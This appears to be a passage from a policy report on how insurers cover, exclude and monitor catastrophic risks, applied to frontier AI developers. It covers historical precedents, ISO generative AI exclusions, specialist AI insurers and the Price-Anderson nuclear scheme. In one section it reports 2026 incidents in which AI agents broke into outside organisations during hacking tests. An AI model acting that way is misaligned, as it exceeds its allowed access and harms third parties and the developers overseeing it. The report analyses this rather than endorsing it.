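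Property insurers adopted an equally broad exclusion in 1957. PropertyCasualty360's *Nuclear Exclusion Clauses In Property Insurance Forms* (2012) describes it as applying to nuclear losses "direct or indirect, proximate or remote", though policies still covered a resulting fire. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, several insurers said the exclusion did not apply to burglaries of evacuated homes. The pools paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs over the accident, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* page.

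Ordinary policies still exclude nuclear accidents, as they have for nearly 70 years. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Nuclear Energy Risks Exclusion* (2025) is a recent version of the exclusion from the London insurance market. The exclusion has not left nuclear operators without insurance.

### From "sudden and accidental" to absolute

By the late 1960s, standard American liability policies covered harm from gradual exposure as well as from sudden accidents, so companies could claim for pollution from years of leaks and dumping. From 1970, insurers excluded pollution unless the discharge was "sudden and accidental". Policyholders argued that "sudden" meant unexpected, and courts in different states reached different conclusions.

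In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up old waste sites even if they had not been negligent. In the mid-1980s insurers replaced the disputed wording with the "absolute" pollution exclusion, which has no exception for sudden accidents. Specialist policies then developed to cover pollution, with the site inspections that Ben-Shahar and Logue describe. Governments created some of the demand for these policies, for example by requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks.

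Insurers wrote the 1970 pollution exclusion to remove the worst part of a risk from coverage and keep covering the rest. When courts read it more narrowly than intended, insurers excluded nearly all of the risk. An AI exclusion that applies only to untested models takes the same approach and could lead to the same result.

### The Year 2000 exclusions

Many older computer systems stored the year as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s, insurers added exclusions for losses caused by such errors to both property and liability policies. Trout says prominent disaster stories led insurers to exclude the risk and to prompt policyholders to fix their technology.

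The insurers' contribution is hard to judge because businesses had strong reasons of their own to keep their computers working. The problem was also unusually easy to act on because it had a known cause, a known remedy and a fixed date. An insurer could ask a client whether it had finished the repairs, but no comparable question would settle whether an AI model is safe. The exclusions remained in use after the danger had passed, and the drug company Merck still had an "Electronic Date Recognition Exclusion" in its property policies for 2017.

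### Terrorism and the federal backstop

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers normally covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers had to pay $32.5 billion. Insurers and reinsurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Trout reports that the premium for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold relative to its cover.

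Construction projects stalled because lenders required terrorism insurance, according to Insurance Journal. In late 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). Insurers must offer terrorism cover, but customers may decline it, and the US Treasury would bear part of the insurers' losses after an attack, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). The Act applies to commercial property and casualty insurance, which includes liability.

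Insurers still depend on this federal support, known as a backstop. When TRIA briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (Office of Senator Crapo). The current programme expires on 31 December 2027. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034, as the American Public Power Association reported, and senators offered their own version as an amendment to a defence bill. An industry representative told Carrier Management (2026) that insurers were already writing policies to account for a possible lapse.

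Congressman Mike Flood, who sponsored the House bill, says the programme has never had to pay a claim (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill*, 2026). The backstop has therefore kept cover on sale for over 20 years at little cost in claims, though one large attack could change that. The lack of claims also means that insurers' behaviour after another such attack is untested.

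### Viruses and business interruption

In 2006, three years after the SARS outbreak, the organisation that drafts much of the standard wording for American insurance policies issued an exclusion for losses caused by viruses and bacteria. The exclusion was for use in commercial property policies, including business interruption cover, which replaces income when a business has to close. These policies cover the policyholder's own losses, so they are not liability insurance.

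When governments closed businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic, many owners filed insurance claims anyway. Most American courts that ruled on these claims sided with the insurers, either because of the virus exclusion or because the virus had not physically damaged the property. Trout says many insurers wrongly believed they had excluded pandemics and then lost in court. That better describes the United Kingdom, where the Supreme Court largely favoured policyholders in a 2021 test case about policies with different wording. Members of Congress proposed a pandemic backstop modelled on TRIA, but it did not become law, and governments mostly supported closed businesses directly.

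### Merck and state-backed cyberattacks

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian company's accounting program to at least 64 countries. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. Merck had property insurance with limits totalling $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. The policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. Most of the insurers refused to pay because a consultant they had hired concluded that the attackers were very likely working for Russia.

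In December 2021 a trial judge ruled for Merck, noting that insurers had kept virtually the same wording for years even as cyberattacks became more common. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023) upheld the ruling, with about $699 million still in dispute. The insurers argued that the word "hostile" in the exclusion covered any government action showing ill will. The appeal judges held that the exclusion required military action, but declined to decide which other cyberattacks it might cover.

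The state's highest court agreed to hear the case, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before the argument (Bloomberg Law, *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim*, 2024). The terms are confidential (Insurance Journal, *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack*, 2024). The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with Zurich in October 2022.

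Merck's policies were property insurance, but war exclusions can also block liability claims. The appeal judges discussed an earlier New Jersey case about Diamond Shamrock, which made the herbicide Agent Orange for the Vietnam War. A war exclusion in the company's liability insurance barred cover for its payments to veterans harmed by the herbicide.

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace in which groups of investors called syndicates sell insurance. In August 2022, before the Merck appeal ended, it told syndicates to address state-backed attacks in their specialist cyber policies, and the new exclusions came into use from 2023. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) sets out the revised rules and sorts the available clauses into seven types. Type 1, the strictest, excludes every state-backed attack. Type 2 excludes attacks that form part of a war and other attacks that significantly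 impair a state. Type 3 has the same exclusions, but when an attack is not part of a war, it still covers losses beyond the impaired state's borders.

If another attack like NotPetya significantly impaired Ukraine outside a war, and an insurer could prove that Russia was responsible, a company with a Type 1 or Type 2 clause would have no cover. A company with a Type 3 clause would be covered for its losses in the United States. Since January 2025, a syndicate that wants to cover cyberattacks in a conventional war has had to do so expressly, for example through a separate product.

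Some syndicates thought Lloyd's 2022 rules put them at a competitive disadvantage because insurers elsewhere did not have to follow them, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024). Lloyd's imposed the rules anyway to limit losses. A body with that much control over policy wording could in principle also require every syndicate to insist on the same safety conditions, so that none could compete by dropping them.

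### Where cover came back

| Risk | Insurance affected | Did cover return, and in what form? | Did a government act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Liability and property | Yes, through pools that inspect sites | Yes, it covered losses above the pools' limit |
| Pollution | Mainly liability | Yes, in specialist policies, often with inspections | Partly, by requiring some operators to prove they could pay |
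| Year 2000 errors | Liability and property | Little need for it once the date had passed | No backstop |
| Terrorism | Property and liability | Yes, insurers must offer it | Yes, it shares large losses |
| Viruses | Property, including business interruption | Mostly no | No backstop, but direct aid to businesses |
| State-backed cyberattacks | Cyber, after a dispute over property policies | Partly, depending on the clause | No, Lloyd's set the rules |

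Insurers resumed covering nuclear power and pollution with inspections as a condition, because the client controlled the source of the danger and an engineer could visit it. The owner of an office tower can do much less about whether terrorists attack, and a restaurant cannot prevent a pandemic, so inspecting them would save an insurer little. The Year 2000 computer problem falls in between, because insurers pressed clients to make repairs but did not have to monitor them for long.

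Like a nuclear operator, an AI developer controls its own safety precautions, because it decides how to test and contain its models. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) treats nuclear power as an encouraging precedent. He argues that lawmakers could assign clear liability and require insurance, while government reinsurance or indemnity covered the risks that the market could not.

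However, cover returned partly because clients could not do business without it. Lenders would not finance buildings without terrorism insurance, and Butler wrote that companies entering the nuclear industry could not risk their own assets on losses above the insurable amount. Frontier developers have already built and released their models without dedicated catastrophe cover. If insurers exclude AI catastrophes, as some have begun to do, developers can still build and release models, so insurers and governments are under less pressure to restore cover.

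The precedents are also a biased sample, because they include only cases where insurers excluded a risk. Insurers have absorbed other shocks without leaving the market. According to Trout, NotPetya cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber premiums stayed stable from 2017 to 2019.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Trout explains the mixed record by separating known unknowns, which are risks that insurers recognise but cannot measure precisely, from unknown unknowns, which they never considered. He finds that insurers price known unknowns fairly well, but unknown unknowns have caused ruinous losses.

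Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power and life insurance. A 1981 study of nuclear premiums found that insurers were assuming roughly one serious accident every 400 reactor years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Life insurers also came through COVID-19 fairly well, because they had long included epidemics in their models. The scale of the September 2001 attacks and the long lockdowns of 2020 did surprise insurers, but he points out that governments and markets did not foresee them either.

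The distinction is harder to apply before a disaster than after one. Property insurers had a virus exclusion 14 years before COVID-19, and terrorists had already caused large insured losses before 2001. Insurers knew about both dangers but misjudged how large the losses could be. The surge in ransomware claims that Schwarcz and Wolff describe began in 2019, before the pandemic, though Trout attributes cyber insurers' heavy losses in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic's unforeseen effects.

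Profits are also weak evidence of accurate pricing. Cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims in 2017, and by Trout's own standard, a figure below 40 percent suggests that they charged too much. He acknowledges that their profits partly reflect exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. He also notes that the nuclear pool's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, has not grown substantially since 1957, although the pool has kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers.

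Safety frameworks already list several AI catastrophes, so these are known unknowns by Trout's definition. He suggests that a law requiring insurance could also make insurers search systematically for threats that nobody has identified. But insurers can recognise a risk and still refuse to cover it. Terrorism became a known unknown in September 2001, and insurers excluded it until Congress required them to offer cover and agreed to share the losses.

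## What insurers now cover and exclude for AI developers

Insurers began excluding AI before it had caused a catastrophe, whereas they excluded terrorism only after one. The new exclusions matter more to the few companies that develop frontier models than to businesses that use AI, because nearly everything a frontier developer sells is generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or code. If a hospital with an AI transcription tool has a general liability policy that excludes harm from generative AI, it is still covered when a visitor slips on a wet floor or a bed collapses. The same policy would cover a frontier developer for little beyond accidents on its own premises.

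### The exclusion forms

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO forms underlie about 82 percent of US property and casualty policies, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. In January 2026 three optional ISO endorsements, which are documents that amend a standard policy, became available for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

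- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that insures products and completed work.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure him. If the developer's general liability policy includes CG 40 47, it would normally not cover his claim. CG 35 08 would have the same effect on separate products cover. CG 40 48 would not affect his claim, because the injury is physical. If the chatbot instead falsely accused him of fraud, either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would remove the cover.

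As Verisk describes them, none of the forms makes an exception for a developer that tests its models well. The forms apply only to general liability insurance, so they don't affect technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) policies.

Some insurers have gone further. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes an "absolute" exclusion from W. R. Berkley for claims arising from the "use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence by any person or entity". Leung and colleagues list one version for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies, and another for general liability. A frontier developer's entire business is "development", so a directors' policy with this exclusion would give its board almost no cover. Because the exclusion applies to "any person or entity", an ordinary business could also lose cover because a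 supplier had used AI.

Philadelphia Insurance has drafted a narrower exclusion for its combined tech E&O and cyber policy. The exclusion removes cover for content the client uses generative AI to create for someone else. Broad wording can work against the insurer. National Law Review points out that a definition of AI wide enough to include predictive text gives the policyholder an argument that the exclusion is ambiguous.

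Verisk is considering more optional exclusions, including one for AI agents, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times. Many agents run on generative models, so the existing forms may already exclude much of the harm agents cause. A separate form would make that exclusion clearer and could let an insurer exclude agents while still covering chatbots.

### Filings and actual use

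Insurers generally file new forms with state regulators before using them. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April 2026 Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to adopt the ISO forms or their own equivalents. In the most widely reported count, Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July, across 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were already in force. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that there had been none in mid-2025.

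These figures count filing records, not policies. An insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably adds 40 records, and it may then attach the form to all of its policies, a few or none. An AIG spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, so its filing is weak evidence of its plans. In July Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Jergler that insurers would probably use the exclusions they had filed, but that nobody would know how widely until policies came up for renewal.

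Later reports differ in emphasis. *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, a Bloomberg Law article by lawyers at Hunton, refers to the "limited rollout" of AI exclusions so far and tells policyholders to worry more about older exclusions for data, technology and professional services. In mid-November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described AI exclusions as spreading through both general liability and E&O policies. Both may be right, since AI exclusions could be spreading quickly while still being uncommon.

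The filings are an even poorer guide to frontier developers' cover. Surplus-lines insurers, which take on risks that ordinary licensed insurers decline, generally do not have to file their policy wording. Leung and colleagues say these insurers sell several specialist AI policies, and a frontier developer may well buy much of its other insurance from them too. A company of that size also has a broker to negotiate its terms.

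Brokers have begun to resist the exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs the brokerage business of Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed such exclusions, according to Hindustan Times. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

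Marsh represents insurance buyers, so it has an interest in wider cover, but its threat to move clients gives insurers a commercial reason to take its position seriously. Studer's letter also acknowledged that AI agents create new risks that insurers, brokers and clients would have to manage together. An insurer that could not exclude agents without losing Marsh's clients might ask for evidence of safeguards instead, which supporters of adherence conditions would welcome. It might equally keep its old wording and ask for no evidence. Another broker, Aon, says more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is still insured through silent cover.

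### What frontier developers have been able to buy

In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had ordinary business insurance. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, 2025), a version of that article, reported that insurance professionals expected AI model providers to struggle to insure all the damages they might have to pay. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money to pay larger claims itself. That cover was about 0.5 percent of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

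The $300 million figure comes from unnamed sources and is a year old, so OpenAI may have bought more cover since, but the market was still small a year later. Munich Re, a reinsurer that also insures AI companies' products, offered up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the largest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He was describing what a company can buy today, whereas Trout's assumption of up to about $20 billion is an estimate of what the industry could raise for one company.

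Insurers can usually impose more conditions when cover is scarce, but a developer with tens of billions in the bank has little reason to change its conduct to keep $300 million of insurance.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. National Law Review reports that the company warns investors its insurance may not be enough for liabilities arising from misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. The company adds that after a catastrophic incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to insure the harm. It also says it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, "or at all".

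Insurers' expertise matters as much as their capacity. More capital would let them offer higher limits, but they could not sensibly make cover depend on Anthropic's safeguards unless they could judge whether those safeguards work.

The warning is weak evidence of what insurers have refused to cover. Companies describe risks broadly in a prospectus, partly so that investors cannot later claim they weren't warned. The IPO specialist Jay Ritter says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that such long lists are common. Commentary on the filing gives no figure for Anthropic's coverage limits and mentions no conditions imposed by its insurers. In its job listing *Head of Insurance & Business Risk*, Anthropic sought someone to build its insurance function "from the ground up", which suggests that the function was at an early stage.

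Anthropic's prospectus lists $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, for a total of $131.7 billion. Anthropic could now pay $20 billion in damages without insurance, whether or not it could in mid-2025, when Trout judged which developers could pay that much. Much of the cash is already needed for about $450 billion of cloud computing commitments over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. A $1 trillion catastrophe would cost more than seven times what the company has on hand.

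OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It confidentially filed a draft registration statement in May 2026, and the statement's description of risks remains private. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said the company will not list in 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

### Specialist AI insurers and what they inspect

A few insurers sell policies written specifically for AI. Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) design such policies and sell them largely with the backing of established insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. The table mainly follows Leung and colleagues' catalogue.

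| Insurer | What it says it covers | Reported limit | Reported checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A guarantee that an AI company gives its customers about how well a model performs | Up to $50 million for model errors | Regular reports from the client after the sale |
| AIUC | Failures by AI agents, such as false output, leaked data and copyright infringement | $50 million | An audit against its AIUC-1 standard |
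| Armilla | Liability for model errors and agent failures, and a separate product warranty | $25 million since January 2026 | Published lists of security threats, used in pricing the warranty |
| Testudo | Liability from generative AI, mainly for medium-sized companies | Not reported | Not reported |

Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018, has the clearest arrangement for monitoring after a sale. For example, a company might sell a model that detects payment fraud and guarantee that it will catch 95 percent of cases. If the model falls short, the company owes its customers compensation and Munich Re reimburses it. The premium rises with the volume of use, each guarantee has its own limit, and regular reporting lets Munich Re notice early if several guarantees are going wrong. This works because both sides can measure the promised result, whereas a promise to prevent a model from helping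 to build a weapon has no comparable success rate to report each month.

AIUC comes closest to making cover depend on a safety standard, because it links its insurance to an audit. Testudo designed its policy to replace the cover that the new general liability exclusions remove, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from the Big "I", an association of insurance agents. Like AIUC-1, Testudo's policy is more useful to a business that has added AI to its products than to a company training frontier models.

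Before selling a policy, insurers of AI risks often run simulations to see how frequently a model makes errors. The *Wall Street Journal* called this a "de facto audit". It also reported that the major AI companies are buying specialist policies partly to reassure investors and regulators, because even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and accepted some of it.

The premium on a small policy can pay for only a small inspection. Trout puts premiums for tech errors and omissions (E&O) insurance at up to 3 percent of the policy limit. At that rate, a $50 million policy brings in $1.5 million a year. The insurer must cover claims, commissions and reinsurance from that, so it can hardly spend $1 million studying one client's models.

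The wording of specialist policies also limits their value to developers. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover a model only if the client has "declared and scheduled" it and uses it for the declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the client cannot explain. No frontier developer can fully explain its models, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that developers cannot fully control what a model does, so an insurer could use that exclusion to contest almost any claim.

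### After the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's prospectus cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of the unintended results of AI autonomy.

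The move towards exclusions began before the incidents, since ISO had published its forms a year earlier. The incidents may have drawn insurers' attention to agents. Verisk's possible new exclusion and Marsh's letter both became public after the summer. Cowbell, an American insurer, announced a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use agents, available from 1 January 2027. It is meant to pay when an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* links this policy to the year's incidents, including break-ins during security testing. The link is based on timing, and no insurer appears to have said publicly that it paid a claim over the break-ins or raised a developer's premium because of them.

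If an AI agent under test broke into the systems of a company that had never done business with the developer, and the company spent $20 million on repairs, it is unclear which of the developer's insurance policies would pay.

- General liability policies usually do not treat lost or altered data as physical damage.
- Tech E&O insurance mainly covers complaints from clients, and this company is not a client.
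- Cyber insurance rarely covers a vulnerability that the developer's agent opens in someone else's system.
- A specialist AI policy may cover only declared models, and the developer may not have declared one that it was still testing.

A court might still find the loss covered, particularly under a broadly worded tech E&O policy. But if all four insurers have a fair argument for refusing to pay, none of them has much reason to check how well the developer contains its test agents. This weakens Weil's argument that precautions against ordinary losses will also prevent catastrophes, because insurers will require those precautions only if they expect to pay for ordinary losses of this kind.

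### Fifty-five threats and twenty-six products

The most systematic study of the market is by Leung and colleagues. They compared 55 threats, mostly from published lists of AI security problems, with 14 AI insurance products, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, excluded, silent or without a public position, using AI models to help find sources. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious code when doubt remained.

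The study found no public position for 969 of the 1,430 combinations of product and threat, or 67.8 percent. Of the remaining 461, insurers appeared to cover 52.7 percent, stay silent on 27.5 percent and exclude 19.7 percent. Eight products appeared to cover false output from models, among the most for any threat. AIUC appeared to cover 44 of the 55 threats, Coalition's cyber endorsement 41, Armilla 30 and Testudo 22. These four products account for more than half of the combinations that appeared to be covered. Munich Re's guarantee appeared to cover 12 threats.

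These percentages do not measure how much AI risk is insured. A product counts as covering a threat if its marketing names the threat, even though the policy itself may be narrower, so the study presents its figure for cover as an upper bound. Each combination also counts equally, whether the limit is $1 million or $50 million. More than half of the products in the study are AI policies designed to provide cover, which also affects the percentages.

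The study's coding of exclusions is deliberately narrow. It counts the ISO forms as excluding only three threats, compared with 39 for Berkley's absolute exclusion for directors' and professional policies. If the ISO forms also excluded 39, and the extra 36 combinations had been coded as having no position, the excluded share would rise from 19.7 to about 26 percent.

A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model's performance worsens as conditions change, though the study found no recorded incidents of it. Three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may be more common than this suggests, since a model that slowly becomes less accurate rarely makes the news. Insurers may also prefer to cover drift because they can measure it and write a guarantee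 about it.

For frontier developers, the most relevant finding is that none of the products covers the combined losses from a failure in a model that thousands of businesses use. Suppose a faulty update causes 5,000 insured businesses to lose $1 million each. Their insurers would owe $5 billion at once and could try to recover it from the developer, subject to any limits in its contracts. A developer with $300 million of insurance would have to pay most of the money itself. The study predicts that insurers will set lower limits for such events or exclude failures by a model provider long before anyone creates a shared fund or a government backstop.

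### Where insurers monitor and where they exclude

Insurers monitor AI mainly where coverage limits are low and performance is easy to measure. They test models for errors before selling specialist policies, and Munich Re receives reports afterwards. They are most willing to exclude AI from general liability policies, though it is unclear how often they do. Under ordinary policies that do not mention AI, an insurer may have to pay for AI losses without having examined a model. There is no public evidence that any insurer checks whether a frontier developer follows its safety framework, and no insurer sells enough coverage to pay for most of the losses from a catastrophe.

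Insurers can address AI losses in a policy without excluding them. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes renewals that set a separate, lower limit for AI losses or attach special conditions to them. For example, an insurer could offer a developer $300 million of tech E&O cover but cap the portion available for harm by its AI agents at $50 million unless an outside tester had checked how the developer contains them. This would reward a specific safeguard without requiring the insurer to judge the developer's whole safety framework.

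The clause that limits coverage to declared models may be the most useful for insurers to build on. A developer that releases a new model every few months would have to return to its insurer each time, and the insurer could ask for the promised test results before adding the model to the policy. The clause would also need to cover changes to safeguards, because a developer can remove them without changing the model.

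## Compulsory nuclear cover under the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operator of an American nuclear power plant to show that it can pay claims. The Act allows other ways of showing this, but operators have always bought insurance. This gives their insurers unusual power over them, because an operator that dislikes its insurer's conditions cannot simply drop the policy and keep operating, as a frontier AI developer can.

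### Why Congress passed the Act

The pools that insurers formed in 1956 could offer only $60 million of liability cover, far less than a severe accident might cost. Power companies and their equipment suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability. In *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) write that the Act aimed to have money ready for victims and to remove the threat of ruinous claims that was keeping private companies away.

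Congress capped total liability for one accident at $560 million, the sum of the insurers' $60 million and the government's $500 million. From 1965 it reduced the government's share as private cover grew. In 1975 it made operators share one another's losses, with each owing up to $5 million per large reactor after a major accident anywhere in the country. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the operators' commitments totalled $400 million and private insurance supplied the other $160 million, so the government no longer had to contribute for large reactors.

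### The money available now

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site must now have $500 million of private liability insurance. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an association of insurance companies. If an accident costs more than $500 million, every operator in the scheme owes a retrospective premium, a payment due only after the event, of up to about $158 million per reactor. If that is not enough, operators can owe another 5 percent, or about $7.9 million per reactor. With the 95 reactors that the NRC counted in July 2025, the total is

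*$500 million + (95 × $158 million) + (95 × $7.9 million) = about $16.26 billion*

The American Nuclear Society gives a total of about $16.1 billion, which is what 94 reactors would produce.

Victims could wait years for much of this money. In 2020 the retrospective premium was about $131 million per reactor, but an operator could be charged at most $20.5 million of it a year, so full payment would have taken seven annual instalments. If operators defaulted, ANI would advance up to $30 million for one accident, less than a fifth of what a single reactor can now owe.

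The total is also the cap on liability. Congress has promised to consider further relief if an accident costs more, but has not committed to a sum. The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 caused more than $200 billion of damage, about 12 times the American cap. In 2020 the American total exceeded the private money available in the next ten countries combined, and China's total was $48 million, according to Arceneaux and colleagues.

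### Who pays, and what victims must prove

The Act channels claims to the plant's operator, whose policy insures anyone liable for an accident except the federal government. If a faulty valve made its manufacturer liable, for example, the operator's policy would cover the manufacturer. Victims can therefore claim against the operator without working out which company was at fault, and insurers do not have to spread limited cover across separate policies for hundreds of suppliers.

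Since 1966 the Act has also made it easier to win a claim after a severe accident that the NRC has formally declared an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Operators and insurers then give up most of their usual defences, including the argument that they took reasonable care. Victims have to prove only their injury or damage, its value, and that radioactive material from the accident caused it. They have at least three years to sue after discovering the injury and its cause.

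The NRC can make such a declaration only if it finds both a substantial release of radioactive material or radiation beyond the site and substantial harm there. The threshold for harm is low compared with the cap. Under rules published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2022), an accident meets it if five people outside the plant die or are hospitalized within 30 days, or if damage there reaches $5 million. Because fault no longer matters after a declaration, an operator cannot reduce what it owes by writing vaguer safety rules.

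Three Mile Island remains the largest test of the insurance. The pools paid roughly $71 million after the 1979 accident, including $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living costs and asked them to return what they did not use, which some did. The pools also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Private insurers had $140 million available at the time of the accident, according to the NRC's backgrounder, so other operators did not have to contribute.

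Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost far more, about $973 million over 12 years, and liability insurance does not pay for that. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance at each site to stabilise and decontaminate a plant after an accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by power companies, sells this insurance.

### How safety affects the premium

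ANI sets each reactor's premium based on its type, size, use, location, containment and operating record. Size and location usually make the most difference, since a large reactor near a city could harm more people. ANI compares each reactor's operating record with those of the other reactors it insures, and lowers or raises the premium accordingly.

Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) inspect plants, review operating incidents and recommend ways to reduce losses, according to ANI's *Engineering* and *Engineering for Safety*. Trout reports that ANI uses its inspections to set an Engineering Rating Factor for each site, which can add a surcharge to the premium.

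But the premium is low. It averaged about $1.1 million for a single-reactor site in 2025, or 0.22 percent of the $500 million limit. Even a surcharge that doubled it would be a modest cost for a power company.

Operators also get much of the premium back. ANI puts about 75 percent of it into a reserve for ten years and then refunds what the industry's claims have not used up. In 2018 it returned about 92 percent of the reserve premiums from 2008. At that rate, an operator that paid a $1.1 million premium would get back about $759,000, for a net cost of about $341,000, ignoring interest. The refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so an operator cannot increase it much by being careful at its own plant.

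### What happens to an operator that slips

Insurers have more power over operators through the policy's terms than through its price. The NRC publishes an older ANI policy form as an example of acceptable wording, though the current form may differ. This form lets the insurers inspect the plant and its records at any time. A representative who finds a condition that seems "unduly dangerous" can ask the operator to correct it without delay. If the operator does not, the insurers can suspend its cover by notifying the operator and the NRC. The suspension starts at midnight at the end of the NRC's next business day after it receives the notice, and lasts until the insurers confirm in writing that the operator has corrected the problem.

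Like cover under the United Kingdom's Insurance Act 2015, the policy resumes once the danger is gone. But suspension depends on what an engineer finds at the plant, not on whether the operator broke a written promise, so the operator could not avoid suspension by rewriting its safety manual. It is unclear how often, if ever, insurers have used this power.

The insurers can also cancel the policy with 90 days' notice to the operator and the NRC, or 30 days' notice if the operator has not paid. An operator without cover would no longer meet the Act's requirements unless it found another acceptable way to pay claims. The NRC can go to court for an order to stop a violation, or for a fine.

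NEIL's influence comes partly from its link to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and share good practice. NEIL requires its members to join INPO, Trout reports. An operator that left INPO would therefore risk its place in NEIL and would struggle to find the required clean-up insurance elsewhere. NEIL also employs engineers to help prevent losses, and its contracts let it demand up to ten times a member's annual premium if it needs money, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*. It has never used that right. It is less clear what NEIL would do to an operator that stayed in INPO but ignored its advice.

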